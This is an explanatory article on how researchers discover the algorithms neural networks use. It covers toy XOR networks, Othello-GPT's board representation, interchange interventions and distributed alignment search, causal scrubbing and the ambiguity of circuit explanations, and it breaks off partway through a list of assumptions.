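# Reading the weights or testing a hypothesis: how researchers discover the algorithms neural networks use

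## What does it mean to find a network's algorithm, and how can the question be framed wrongly?

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants a training procedure has adjusted, example by example, until the outputs are right. Its builders choose the shape of the formula and the training procedure, but not the method by which the finished network gets from an input to an answer, and in most cases they do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research aimed at finding it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units. The field took its present shape around 2020, when researchers began to describe networks as readable parts joined into "circuits".

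*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a network's algorithm into what the steps are and where in the network each step happens. Without the locations, the steps might describe a different program that happens to give the same answers.

### A network small enough to write down

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the function of two inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons and an output are enough to calculate it:

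- neuron 1 = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- output = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants, adds everything up and replaces a negative result with zero. Training sets these constants, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' values on a particular input are called activations. For *a* = *b* = 1, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. That output is a logit, the score a network gives to a possible answer before another formula turns scores into probabilities. Here any logit above one half counts as the answer 1. A network with many possible answers has a logit for each.

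If the inputs were the words "yes" and "no" instead of numbers, the network would also need a learned vector, or list of numbers, to represent each word. This vector is called an embedding. Language models have an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary.

A network with different weights can also get all four cases right. Suppose neuron 1 is max(0, *a* − *b*), neuron 2 is max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is their sum. The earlier network counts the ones and corrects the count when there are two, whereas this one has a separate detector for each way the inputs can differ. The two networks give the same answers on zeros and ones, but their weights show that they compute those answers differently, and their outputs can differ on other inputs. Given 2 and 0, the counting network outputs 0 and the detector network outputs 2.

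### Components first, or roles first

Real networks have millions of weights or more, so a quick look at the weights isn't enough to identify the algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for finding it into two kinds. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, describe what each one does, and then check the descriptions. In concept-based interpretability, researchers first propose concepts that the network might use, then look for components that correspond to them.

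Researchers can look for a whole algorithm in two closely related ways. In bottom-up weight inspection, they look for structure in the weights and activations before committing to a candidate algorithm. In hypothesis-first testing, they write down a candidate algorithm and then intervene on the network to see whether it behaves as the candidate predicts. On the counting network, someone working bottom-up would print the weights, notice that neuron 2 stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, and work out the rest of the algorithm from there. Someone working hypothesis-first would write "one neuron detects whether both inputs are 1", guess which neuron it is, overwrite its activation, and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

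The two practices overlap. Checking a description is itself a hypothesis test, and a bottom-up search already assumes something about which components are worth examining. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They want researchers to treat the choice of object (neuron, direction, circuit) as a hypothesis too. Hypothesis-first testing has a matching weakness in that no systematic method exists for choosing the candidates, as Méloux and colleagues note. Sharkey and colleagues support reverse engineering with the case of a small network that learned to add numbers by a method based on waves. Nobody had listed that method as a candidate, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

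### Four ways of being wrong

The simplest mistake is to choose the wrong hypothesis. Suppose someone knows that an XOR network either counts or uses two detectors, and guesses that it uses detectors when it actually counts. Because the right answer is one of the two hypotheses, a good experiment will reveal it.

Stating all the candidate algorithms in the wrong variables is worse. If each candidate refers to a quantity that the network does not track, even the best one is wrong.

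An explanation can also be true but incomplete if it gets the steps right for some inputs, or for one part of the network, but leaves out something else that contributes to the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the standard criterion for whether an explanation matches a network is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

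Finally, a researcher may assume that there is a single algorithm to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on XOR networks with two hidden layers of three neurons, which are small enough to enumerate every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from input to output. In one such network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions (swaps of internal values between inputs) to search for places where the network might implement each one. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including placements of both algorithms.

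In these toy networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the same network had to learn several logic gates at once, which is closer to the situation of a real model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Méloux and colleagues allow that having many explanations may do no harm if one only wants to predict and control the network. But it weakens the claim that the network runs one particular algorithm.

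A framing error is a mistake in the variables, units or assumptions that all the candidate explanations share, so none of them can be right. Examples include choosing the wrong variables and assuming that the network uses a single algorithm. An incomplete explanation is different because researchers can fix it by adding to it, while keeping everything it already contains.

A test among fixed candidates may miss a framing error because it only scores the candidates on the list. If they all score badly, the researcher may blame the measuring instrument. They may also score well despite the error. For example, one hypothesis about the counting network is that neuron 1 computes OR ("at least one input is 1"), neuron 2 computes AND ("both are"), and the answer is 1 when OR holds and AND does not. If we overwrite either neuron with any value it takes on another input, the network's answer always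 agrees with this hypothesis. Yet neuron 1 holds a count, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The difference shows only in the raw logit. When both inputs are 1 and neuron 2 is overwritten with 0, the logit is 2, but it would be 1 if neuron 1 held OR.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, mine and theirs

The best-documented change of variables in the field comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. It has eight layers and the same basic design as a language model. Its only input is the list of moves so far, with one token for each of the 60 squares on which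 a player can move (the four centre squares start full). It represents each move as an embedding of 512 numbers and outputs 60 logits that score the possible next moves.

The top-scoring move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. So they asked whether the network's activations represented the state of the board, which is not part of its input. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty.

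Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, never got their error below 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of neurons got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves per case was 0.12, against 2.68 with no intervention. They concluded that the network has and uses a representation of the board, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

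The conclusion that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly came from a framing error. Neel Nanda reported this in March 2023 in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, which describes a weekend he spent analyzing the network. He started with a belief that networks store features as simple directions in their activations, and a suspicion that the earlier techniques were too powerful to be trustworthy, but he had no rival account of the board to test. He took one game, changed its 30th move so that a certain square went from legal to illegal, and copied activations from one version into the other to see which mattered. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the difference in that square's logit.

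Within a game, that neuron fired on alternate moves, but these were black's moves in some games and white's in others. In some of the positions where it fired most strongly, black was on one particular square and white on its diagonal neighbour, while in others the colours were reversed. When Nanda flipped the colours on every other move, the pattern became consistent, with an opponent's disc on the first square and one of the mover's own on the second. He guessed that linear probes had failed because the game is turn-based, trained new ones on black's and white's turns separately, and got near-perfect accuracy. Some parts of the network attended only to every second move, but he noticed this earlier hint only afterwards.

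Simple arithmetic shows why a linear probe failed on the old labels. If *s* is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and *m* is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, then a disc is black when *s* × *m* = +1. This product is XOR in another notation, so no weighted sum of *s* and *m* can reproduce it. A probe with an extra layer can compute XOR, and Nanda suspects that the successful probes had learned to do this. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would have scored about 76%, which is roughly what the linear probes achieved.

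Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, confirmed the result systematically. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6%, against 75% for black, white and empty. They could now change a disc just by adding a fixed vector to the activations, with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method on the same benchmark. The wrong variables had therefore scored almost as well as the right ones on the intervention test. This makes sense because whose turn it is is fixed within any single position, so "mine" and "theirs" each match one colour. To separate the two descriptions, an experimenter would have to carry a square's value from a position with black to move into one with white to move, and nobody has a reason to try that before considering that the network might use "mine" and "theirs".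 Nanda and colleagues call the episode a case of "projecting our preconceptions".

Later work has upheld the change of variables. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the linear code in networks they trained themselves. The linear account may still need different units. It has 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered those directions from a smaller set of parts: an embedding for each square, an embedding for each of the three contents, and a rule for combining them. Their probe matches the accuracy of linear probes with a little over half as many parameters. Interventions bring the error close to zero under either description, so here too the test does not distinguish between them.

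### What the board leaves out

Even with the right variables, it is true but incomplete to say that Othello-GPT works out the board and then reads off the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got the whole board right with the layer at which the network's provisional move predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves often came first. The effect persisted when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the discs that make each move legal. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average error of 0.112, against 1.988 for no intervention. They hypothesise that several circuits work side by side, and that simpler ones suffice when few squares remain empty.

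The account also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues had trained a second version on about 140,000 championship games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and colleagues found that a championship-trained network does not treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening sequence but rejects the same move after another that leads to the identical position.

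Even for the version trained on random games, "work out the board" may not describe a single algorithm. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many local rules, each tied to a few particular squares. One rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. When this rule is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct it. They also found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to a small set of disc patterns that make one particular move legal. Their best guess is that the network has a large collection of such rules and no compact procedure, although they could not rule out a compact one running alongside.

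A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues objected that the contrast between an algorithm and a collection of separate rules may be false. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a collection of unrelated local tests if it were unrolled so that all its checks ran at the same time. Othello-GPT largely has to work in parallel, since it has eight layers in which to process up to 60 moves and cannot loop. On this view, researchers should find out whether some short description generates the whole list of rules. If one does, the network has an algorithm, and a neuron-by-neuron search could miss it.

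## How does hypothesis-first interchange testing work?

The most developed form of hypothesis-first testing swaps internal values between inputs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe three stages in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Researchers write a candidate algorithm, look for places in the network that could hold its variables, and then swap the contents of those places to see whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts.

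Their example is a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs the sum. The sum is always right, so the researchers only need to find out how the network computes it.

### From a candidate to a score

The candidate takes the form of a high-level causal model, which is a few named variables and a rule for computing each from the others. Here are two candidates for the adding network:

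- Candidate one: *S* = *x* + *y*, then answer = *S* + *z*
- Candidate two: *T* = *y* + *z*, then answer = *x* + *T*

Both give the right sum on every input, so no amount of ordinary testing can tell them apart.

The researcher then proposes an alignment map, which pairs each variable with the part of the network thought to store it. Suppose a group of neurons, L, might hold an intermediate sum. L holds *S* under candidate one and *T* under candidate two.

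An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 9). The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations in L. She then runs it on the base, overwrites L with the recorded activations, and lets the rest of the network finish the calculation. Without the swap, the answer would be 6. With it, the answer distinguishes the two candidates for what L holds. If L holds *x* + *y*, the swap puts 4 + 5 = 9 there and the network adds the base's *z*, giving 12. If L holds *y* + *z*, the swap puts 5 + 9 = 14 there and the network adds the base's *x*, giving 15.

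The test doesn't establish either candidate, though. An answer of 12 would also fit a third hypothesis, that L holds only *z*, because 1 + 2 + 9 is also 12. Some pairs of inputs don't even separate the first two candidates, because both predict the same answer whenever *x* and *z* change by the same amount between base and source. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with one such source, (4, 5, 6), for which both candidates predict 12.

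Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the candidate give the same answer. Write N(*b*; L ← *s*) for the network's answer on base *b* when L holds its activations from source *s*, and A(*b*; V ← *s*) for the candidate's answer when its variable V holds its value from *s*. With *n* possible inputs,

accuracy = (number of pairs *b*, *s* for which N(*b*; L ← *s*) = A(*b*; V ← *s*)) ÷ *n*²

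The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the network stores *x* + *y* in L, candidate one scores 100% there. Candidate two scores 6.7%, the share of pairs on which the two candidates' predictions match.

This test is stricter than checking the network's answers. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a network can get every ordinary input right and still fail many swaps, which means it has found a good solution other than the candidate algorithm. Researchers who want a network to follow a chosen algorithm can also use the same comparison as a training objective.

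The swap itself, which many researchers call activation patching, doesn't require a candidate. Nanda used it on Othello-GPT just to see which activations mattered.

### What a perfect score would establish

Behind the score is an all-or-nothing relation called constructive abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it through the alignment map. The map divides the network's neurons into groups that do not overlap, one for each variable of the candidate, plus a group of leftovers that the candidate ignores. For each variable's group, it also has a rule that translates activations into values of that variable. Call the whole set of rules τ. The candidate A is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every input *x* and every intervention I ← *i* that has a counterpart in the candidate,

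τ( N with I ← *i*, run on *x* ) = A with τ(I ← *i*), run on τ(*x*)

I ← *i* means fixing the neurons in I at the activations *i*. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the candidate's terms. On the right, she translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the candidate. The two sides must produce the same values.

To derive the translation for the intermediate variables, the researcher runs the network and the candidate on the same input and takes the activations in L to mean the value *S* has. If two inputs produce identical activations in L but different values of *S*, the translation is inconsistent and the candidate fails under that map. The translation is defined only for activations that some real input produces, so the researcher takes the activations for the test from a source input instead of making them up.

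Researchers can test every possible swap only for small problems, so for larger ones they test a sample. One of the paper's examples has two intermediate variables and four input positions, each holding one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. Even this example requires 6,561 swaps to test each variable alone, and 531,441 to test both together when each variable's value comes from its own source input.

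The accuracy is also weaker than the definition in that it compares only final answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention, not the variables and mechanisms that produced it. This is why the XOR network passed as having a neuron that held OR when the neuron held a count.

### Variables that do not sit in particular neurons

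Dividing neurons into separate groups assumes that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong in a network of two neurons that computes AND:

- neuron 1 = 0.94*a* − 0.34*b*
- neuron 2 = 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*
- answer = 1 if neuron 1 + neuron 2 is more than 1.8

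The obvious candidate algorithm stores *a* in one neuron and *b* in the other, and answers 1 if both are 1. One test uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swaps neuron 1. If neuron 1 held *a*, the answer would change to 1. But after the swap the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the answer stays 0.

Rejecting the candidate would be a mistake. The constants 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, and the network stores *a* and *b* on axes turned by that angle. If the axes are turned back, the first coordinate is exactly *a*, the second is exactly *b*, and every swap of a coordinate gives the predicted result.

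Distributed alignment search, or DAS, searches for such a rotation automatically. The researcher picks a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable, and starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space. For each base and source, the procedure rotates both sets of activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's answer with the one the candidate predicts. Gradient descent, the method used to train networks, adjusts the rotation so that the two answers agree more often, while the network's weights and the candidate stay fixed.

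Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" when the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The candidate algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results reached 100% accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of neurons in the same network got no higher than 60% for this candidate, a result that a researcher might well have read as refuting it. A rival candidate that stores only the identity of the first object stayed close to 50%, although it would also solve the task perfectly.

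In a second experiment, a language model had to say whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A candidate algorithm with a variable for "the first word implies the second" scored 100%. But when Geiger and colleagues ran a second search inside the dimensions that held this variable, they could split those dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check found no such split in the network that compared objects. A perfect score therefore shows that the dimensions play the variable's role, but the researchers needed a further hypothesis about their contents to find that they did so using different variables.

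DAS still requires someone to choose the number of dimensions. To try every possible number for a layer of 1,024 neurons, a researcher would in principle have to run it 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number during training. It puts the rotated coordinates in order and assigns each variable a consecutive group of them, with adjustable boundaries. The boundaries start soft, meaning that coordinates near them are only partly swapped, so gradient descent can move them gradually. They harden during training until each coordinate is swapped fully or not at all. Where the search succeeded, a variable needed only 5–10% of the space.

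### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues used the new method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model built to follow instructions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical outside small, controlled settings. Wu's team told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave it a price between $0.00 and $9.99. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time when the two amounts were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. When the gap was smaller or larger, it made too many errors for its behavior to be worth explaining.

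The researchers wrote down four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The first stores whether the price is above the lower limit and checks the upper limit in the final step. The second stores both this and whether the price is below the upper limit. The third stores the midpoint between the limits and outputs yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the limits. The fourth stores the pair of limits as a single item and compares the price with it in the final step.

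A made-up pair of inputs shows how swaps can tell the hypotheses apart. Let the base be a price of 5.00 with limits of 2.00 and 6.00, and the source a price of 3.00 with limits of 4.00 and 8.00. The source price is not above its lower limit. If Alpaca stores that fact, moving it into the base should change the answer from yes to no. If it stores the midpoint, the swap brings in 6.00. The base price is 1.00 away from that, which is within half the base's range (2.00), so the answer stays yes. If it stores the limits, the base price falls between 4.00 and 8.00, and the answer also stays yes.

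Wu and colleagues ran the search in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each token from the start of the price, and kept the best of three attempts. The table gives the highest accuracy found anywhere in the model, next to the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| What the candidate stores | Best accuracy | Random rotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 | accepted |
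| Above the lower limit? Below the upper? | 0.86 | 0.50 | accepted |
| Midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 | rejected |
| The two limits as one item | 0.72 | 0.60 | rejected |

The random baselines matter because a meaningless rotation already scores about 0.60, which makes 0.72 less impressive than it looks. The baseline is higher for the last two candidates because their swaps change the answer less often. Even with these baselines, there is no fixed score below which a hypothesis is rejected. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy as still the usual single measure, but argues that middling scores are especially hard to interpret and don't show on which inputs a hypothesis holds.

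The two accepted candidates are compatible because the first is a less detailed version of the second. The first candidate's higher score is not a reason to prefer it. Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once is harder and lowers the scores slightly, so a candidate can score a few points higher because it specifies less.

They also checked whether the alignment depended on the particular prompts. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy fell only to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the two-limit candidate still scored 0.71, which suggests that the model was using the same method there and narrowly missing the right answer. As a control, they searched an untrained model of the same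 design. Accuracy there reached at most 0.69, about the same as always predicting the most common answer, and fell to zero on every robustness check.

### Causal scrubbing

The other main hypothesis-first test makes changes that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, starts from a diagram of the network's computation, a diagram of the proposed explanation, and a list of which parts correspond. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The procedure swaps as many of them as it can at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

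Suppose an explanation says that part A of a network checks whether the first input number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C are irrelevant. Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless:

- Activations with the same meaning can replace each other. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so A's activation on one can stand in for its activation on the other.
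- Anything the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any input at all. This applies to C, and also to the second and third numbers as they feed into A.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each part, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the value that part is supposed to represent, then repeats this for whatever feeds into the part, until it reaches the inputs. A single run may combine fragments of dozens of inputs. Redwood Research prefers this to the common practice of setting a part to zero or to its average, because those values can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

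The result is a percentage, where 100% means the network performs as well as before and 0% means it does no better than with shuffled labels. Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation involved three attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the input. According to this explanation, two heads check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when it included a detailed account of how the first two heads work, 84% when it included a detailed account of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. The explanation was roughly right, but each detailed account was slightly wrong.

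Researchers tested the standard account of "induction" in a small language model, which is that the model predicts B will follow A because it did earlier in the text. The simple version of this account recovered 35%. That rose to 86% when they let the mechanism match three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information take some additional routes through the network, so the simple version was incomplete rather than wrongly framed.

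In an interchange test, the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer for each swap, whereas in causal scrubbing it predicts that performance will stay the same. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model. Researchers use that model only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them the network detects.

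Few researchers adopted the method. In a later review, one member of the team described the method's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and guessed that others avoided it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A colleague replied that it had worked fairly well on toy networks.

### The case for testing, and where candidates come from

Proponents of interchange testing argue that it turns explanations of networks into proper scientific hypotheses. The candidate algorithm and the alignment map together predict an exact answer for every swap, so anyone can check the predictions, and a failure is hard to reinterpret. Researchers can also measure and set every value in a network exactly, whereas they cannot rerun a brain or an economy with one variable changed. Geiger and colleagues conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that claims about networks can meet "the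 highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

The evidence is also causal. A probe can find information that a network never uses, and the 2021 paper constructs a small network in which this happens. A swap changes the answer only if later layers use what was swapped. Each candidate algorithm gets a score between 0 and 1 on the same network, so researchers can compare explanations they would otherwise have to choose between by taste. The Alpaca study compared four algorithms this way that ordinary testing could not have told apart.

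Wu and colleagues write that a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score doesn't prove that the structure is absent, because a rotation can miss variables that the network stores in a strongly nonlinear way. They also caution that researchers can only test the causal models they think of.

In the studies above, the candidate algorithms came from people who already knew how to do the task. The adding algorithm is how a person might add three numbers, and the algorithm for comparing pairs of objects is the standard assumption in cognitive science. In their 2021 case study, Geiger and colleagues took candidates from the logical rules used to generate the correct answers in their dataset. A language model that got 88% of these problems right partly followed the rules, while a simpler network that got 46% right showed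 no sign of following them. Taking candidates from known methods is sensible when the network might have learned one of them, but it helps little when the network has found a different method.

DAS has automated much of the search for where a network represents a variable, but a researcher still has to propose the variable. On Othello-GPT, they would have had to think of "mine" and "theirs" before using DAS to look for them.

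## When does an interchange test expose a wrong hypothesis, and when does it let one through?

The way a hypothesis fails an interchange test can suggest a better hypothesis. In two studies from 2025, researchers started with hypotheses that correctly predicted the results of only some swaps, and used the failures to build new ones.

### Finding who loves pie

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". The prevailing account was that models do this by position, first working out that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieving the name from that pair. Interchange tests had supported this account for lists of two or three pairs, but the evidence was weaker for lists of seven. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of twenty.

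They also wrote down two alternatives. In the lexical account, the model looks for the group that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive account, it carries a pointer to the answer itself. The model needs a pointer because a language model can only look back at earlier words. When it processes "Ann", it has not yet reached "pie", so it cannot mark "Ann" as the person who loves pie. To answer the question, it has to pick up a pointer to "Ann" at the word "pie" and then follow it back.

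The researchers chose inputs for which each account predicts a different answer. In one base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers then copied the model's activations at the last token from the source into the base at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

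| What the copied activations hold | Predicted answer on the base |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second pair" | jam |
| The word in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, position predicted the answers well for groups at the start and end of a twenty-group list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. Some of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive account. Many matched none of the three accounts but clustered around the position that the older, positional account predicted. The model seemed to be using position, but with imprecise information about it.

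The reflexive account needed a further check, because the model would answer "pie" whether the swap copied a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. So the researchers changed the source answer to "cod", which did not appear in the base. If the activations held the word itself, the model should have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they made the same swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. This showed that the model does not just avoid naming things that are not on the list.

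Their new candidate adds the three mechanisms together. If position picks out group *p*, the question word picks out group *l*, and the pointer picks out group *r*, then

score of group *i* = *w*₁ × bell curve centred on *p*, at *i* + *w*₂ (if *i* = *l*) + *w*₃ (if *i* = *r*)

The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list. The researchers fitted its width and the three weights to the results of swaps, then tested the formula on combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* they had held back. On a scale where 1 means that predicted and actual probabilities match exactly, the formula averaged 0.95. The old account averaged 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. A blurred position term alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for, so much of the old account's error came from treating position as exact.

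The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The position account was therefore true but incomplete, and the new formula still includes its variable. The earlier tests were right about short lists, where models rely mostly on position.

### Different candidates for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They listed seven candidates for what a layer might hold: one of the numbers (*x*, *y* or *z*), the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. If a layer had already added *x* and *y* but not *z*, the candidate *x* + *y* should score close to 100% there.

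They used DAS to look for each quantity in each layer. Up to layer 4, the numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, only the total fitted all inputs, and it had a perfect score in every layer. That score is uninformative, because a swap that transfers everything the network needs from the source will produce the source's answer whatever method the network uses. Among the sums of two numbers, *x* + *y* did best, probably because the model has access to *x* but not *z* when it processes *y*.

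Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a candidate that scores, say, 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They suspected that the mistake was assuming that a layer is at the same stage of the calculation for every input. They therefore propose a combined candidate in which, for example, the layer holds *x* + *y* for some inputs and only *y* for others.

To build one, they recorded for every pair of inputs whether a swap in each direction gave the predicted answer. They then gave each candidate the largest group of inputs they could find on which it reached a chosen accuracy, and assigned any remaining inputs to the uninformative total. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues had also looked for groups of inputs on which a candidate holds, but they required every swap within a group to succeed, so a single failure could break up the group.

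The combinations covered more inputs than the individual candidates when the required accuracy was 90% or higher. The gain was clearest on a second task, in which the model evaluated logical expressions such as NOT (true AND NOT false). When the required accuracy was 100%, some candidates covered at most half of the 64 possible expressions alone but 75% when combined, and another combination covered 88%. When the requirement was 80%, every candidate covered every input by itself, so combining them added no coverage.

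Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers assigned inputs to candidates according to which swaps had succeeded. The resulting list of inputs doesn't explain why the layer would be at a different stage for them. A rule stated in advance, such as "the model adds *x* and *y* first when *x* is small", would be a stronger hypothesis. The network might also be using some quantity that was not among the seven. Even so, the middling scores exposed a mistaken assumption shared by all seven candidates, that each layer is at the same stage for every input.

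### Many algorithms with perfect scores

A perfect score can be harder to interpret than a middling one, because several hypotheses can earn it. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by hand on an XOR network and also listed all 56 formulas up to three levels deep that compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT. In one example network, four of the 56 passed every swap. They also counted the ways a formula could be placed in each network and pass every swap. The median count per network rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement.

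Their other search, which starts from circuits and then interprets the neurons, shows where some of this ambiguity comes from. In one circuit with 24 valid readings, a neuron means "the inputs are not both 1" if activations above −0.003 count as true, and "neither input is 1" if only activations above 0.321 do. For both readings to work, the neuron's activation must be low when both inputs are 1, intermediate when one is, and high when neither is, so it encodes the number of 1s in reverse. Because the search allowed only logic gates, it split this count at two different places and reported each split as a different algorithm. If it had allowed counts as variables, one description would have covered both.

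Allowing counts would still not settle where an algorithm is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that exact agreement between two models under matching interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. Méloux and colleagues also could not single out one explanation by preferring the simplest.

To see whether the problem persists in larger networks, they trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. But they had made those layers only three neurons wide to make the search feasible, so the result is weak evidence about language models. For larger models, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and concludes that the evidence for a circuit does not hold across those choices.

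### Alignment maps that do the computing

DAS restricts its alignment maps to rotations, which can miss variables stored nonlinearly, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, under five assumptions:

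- The inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
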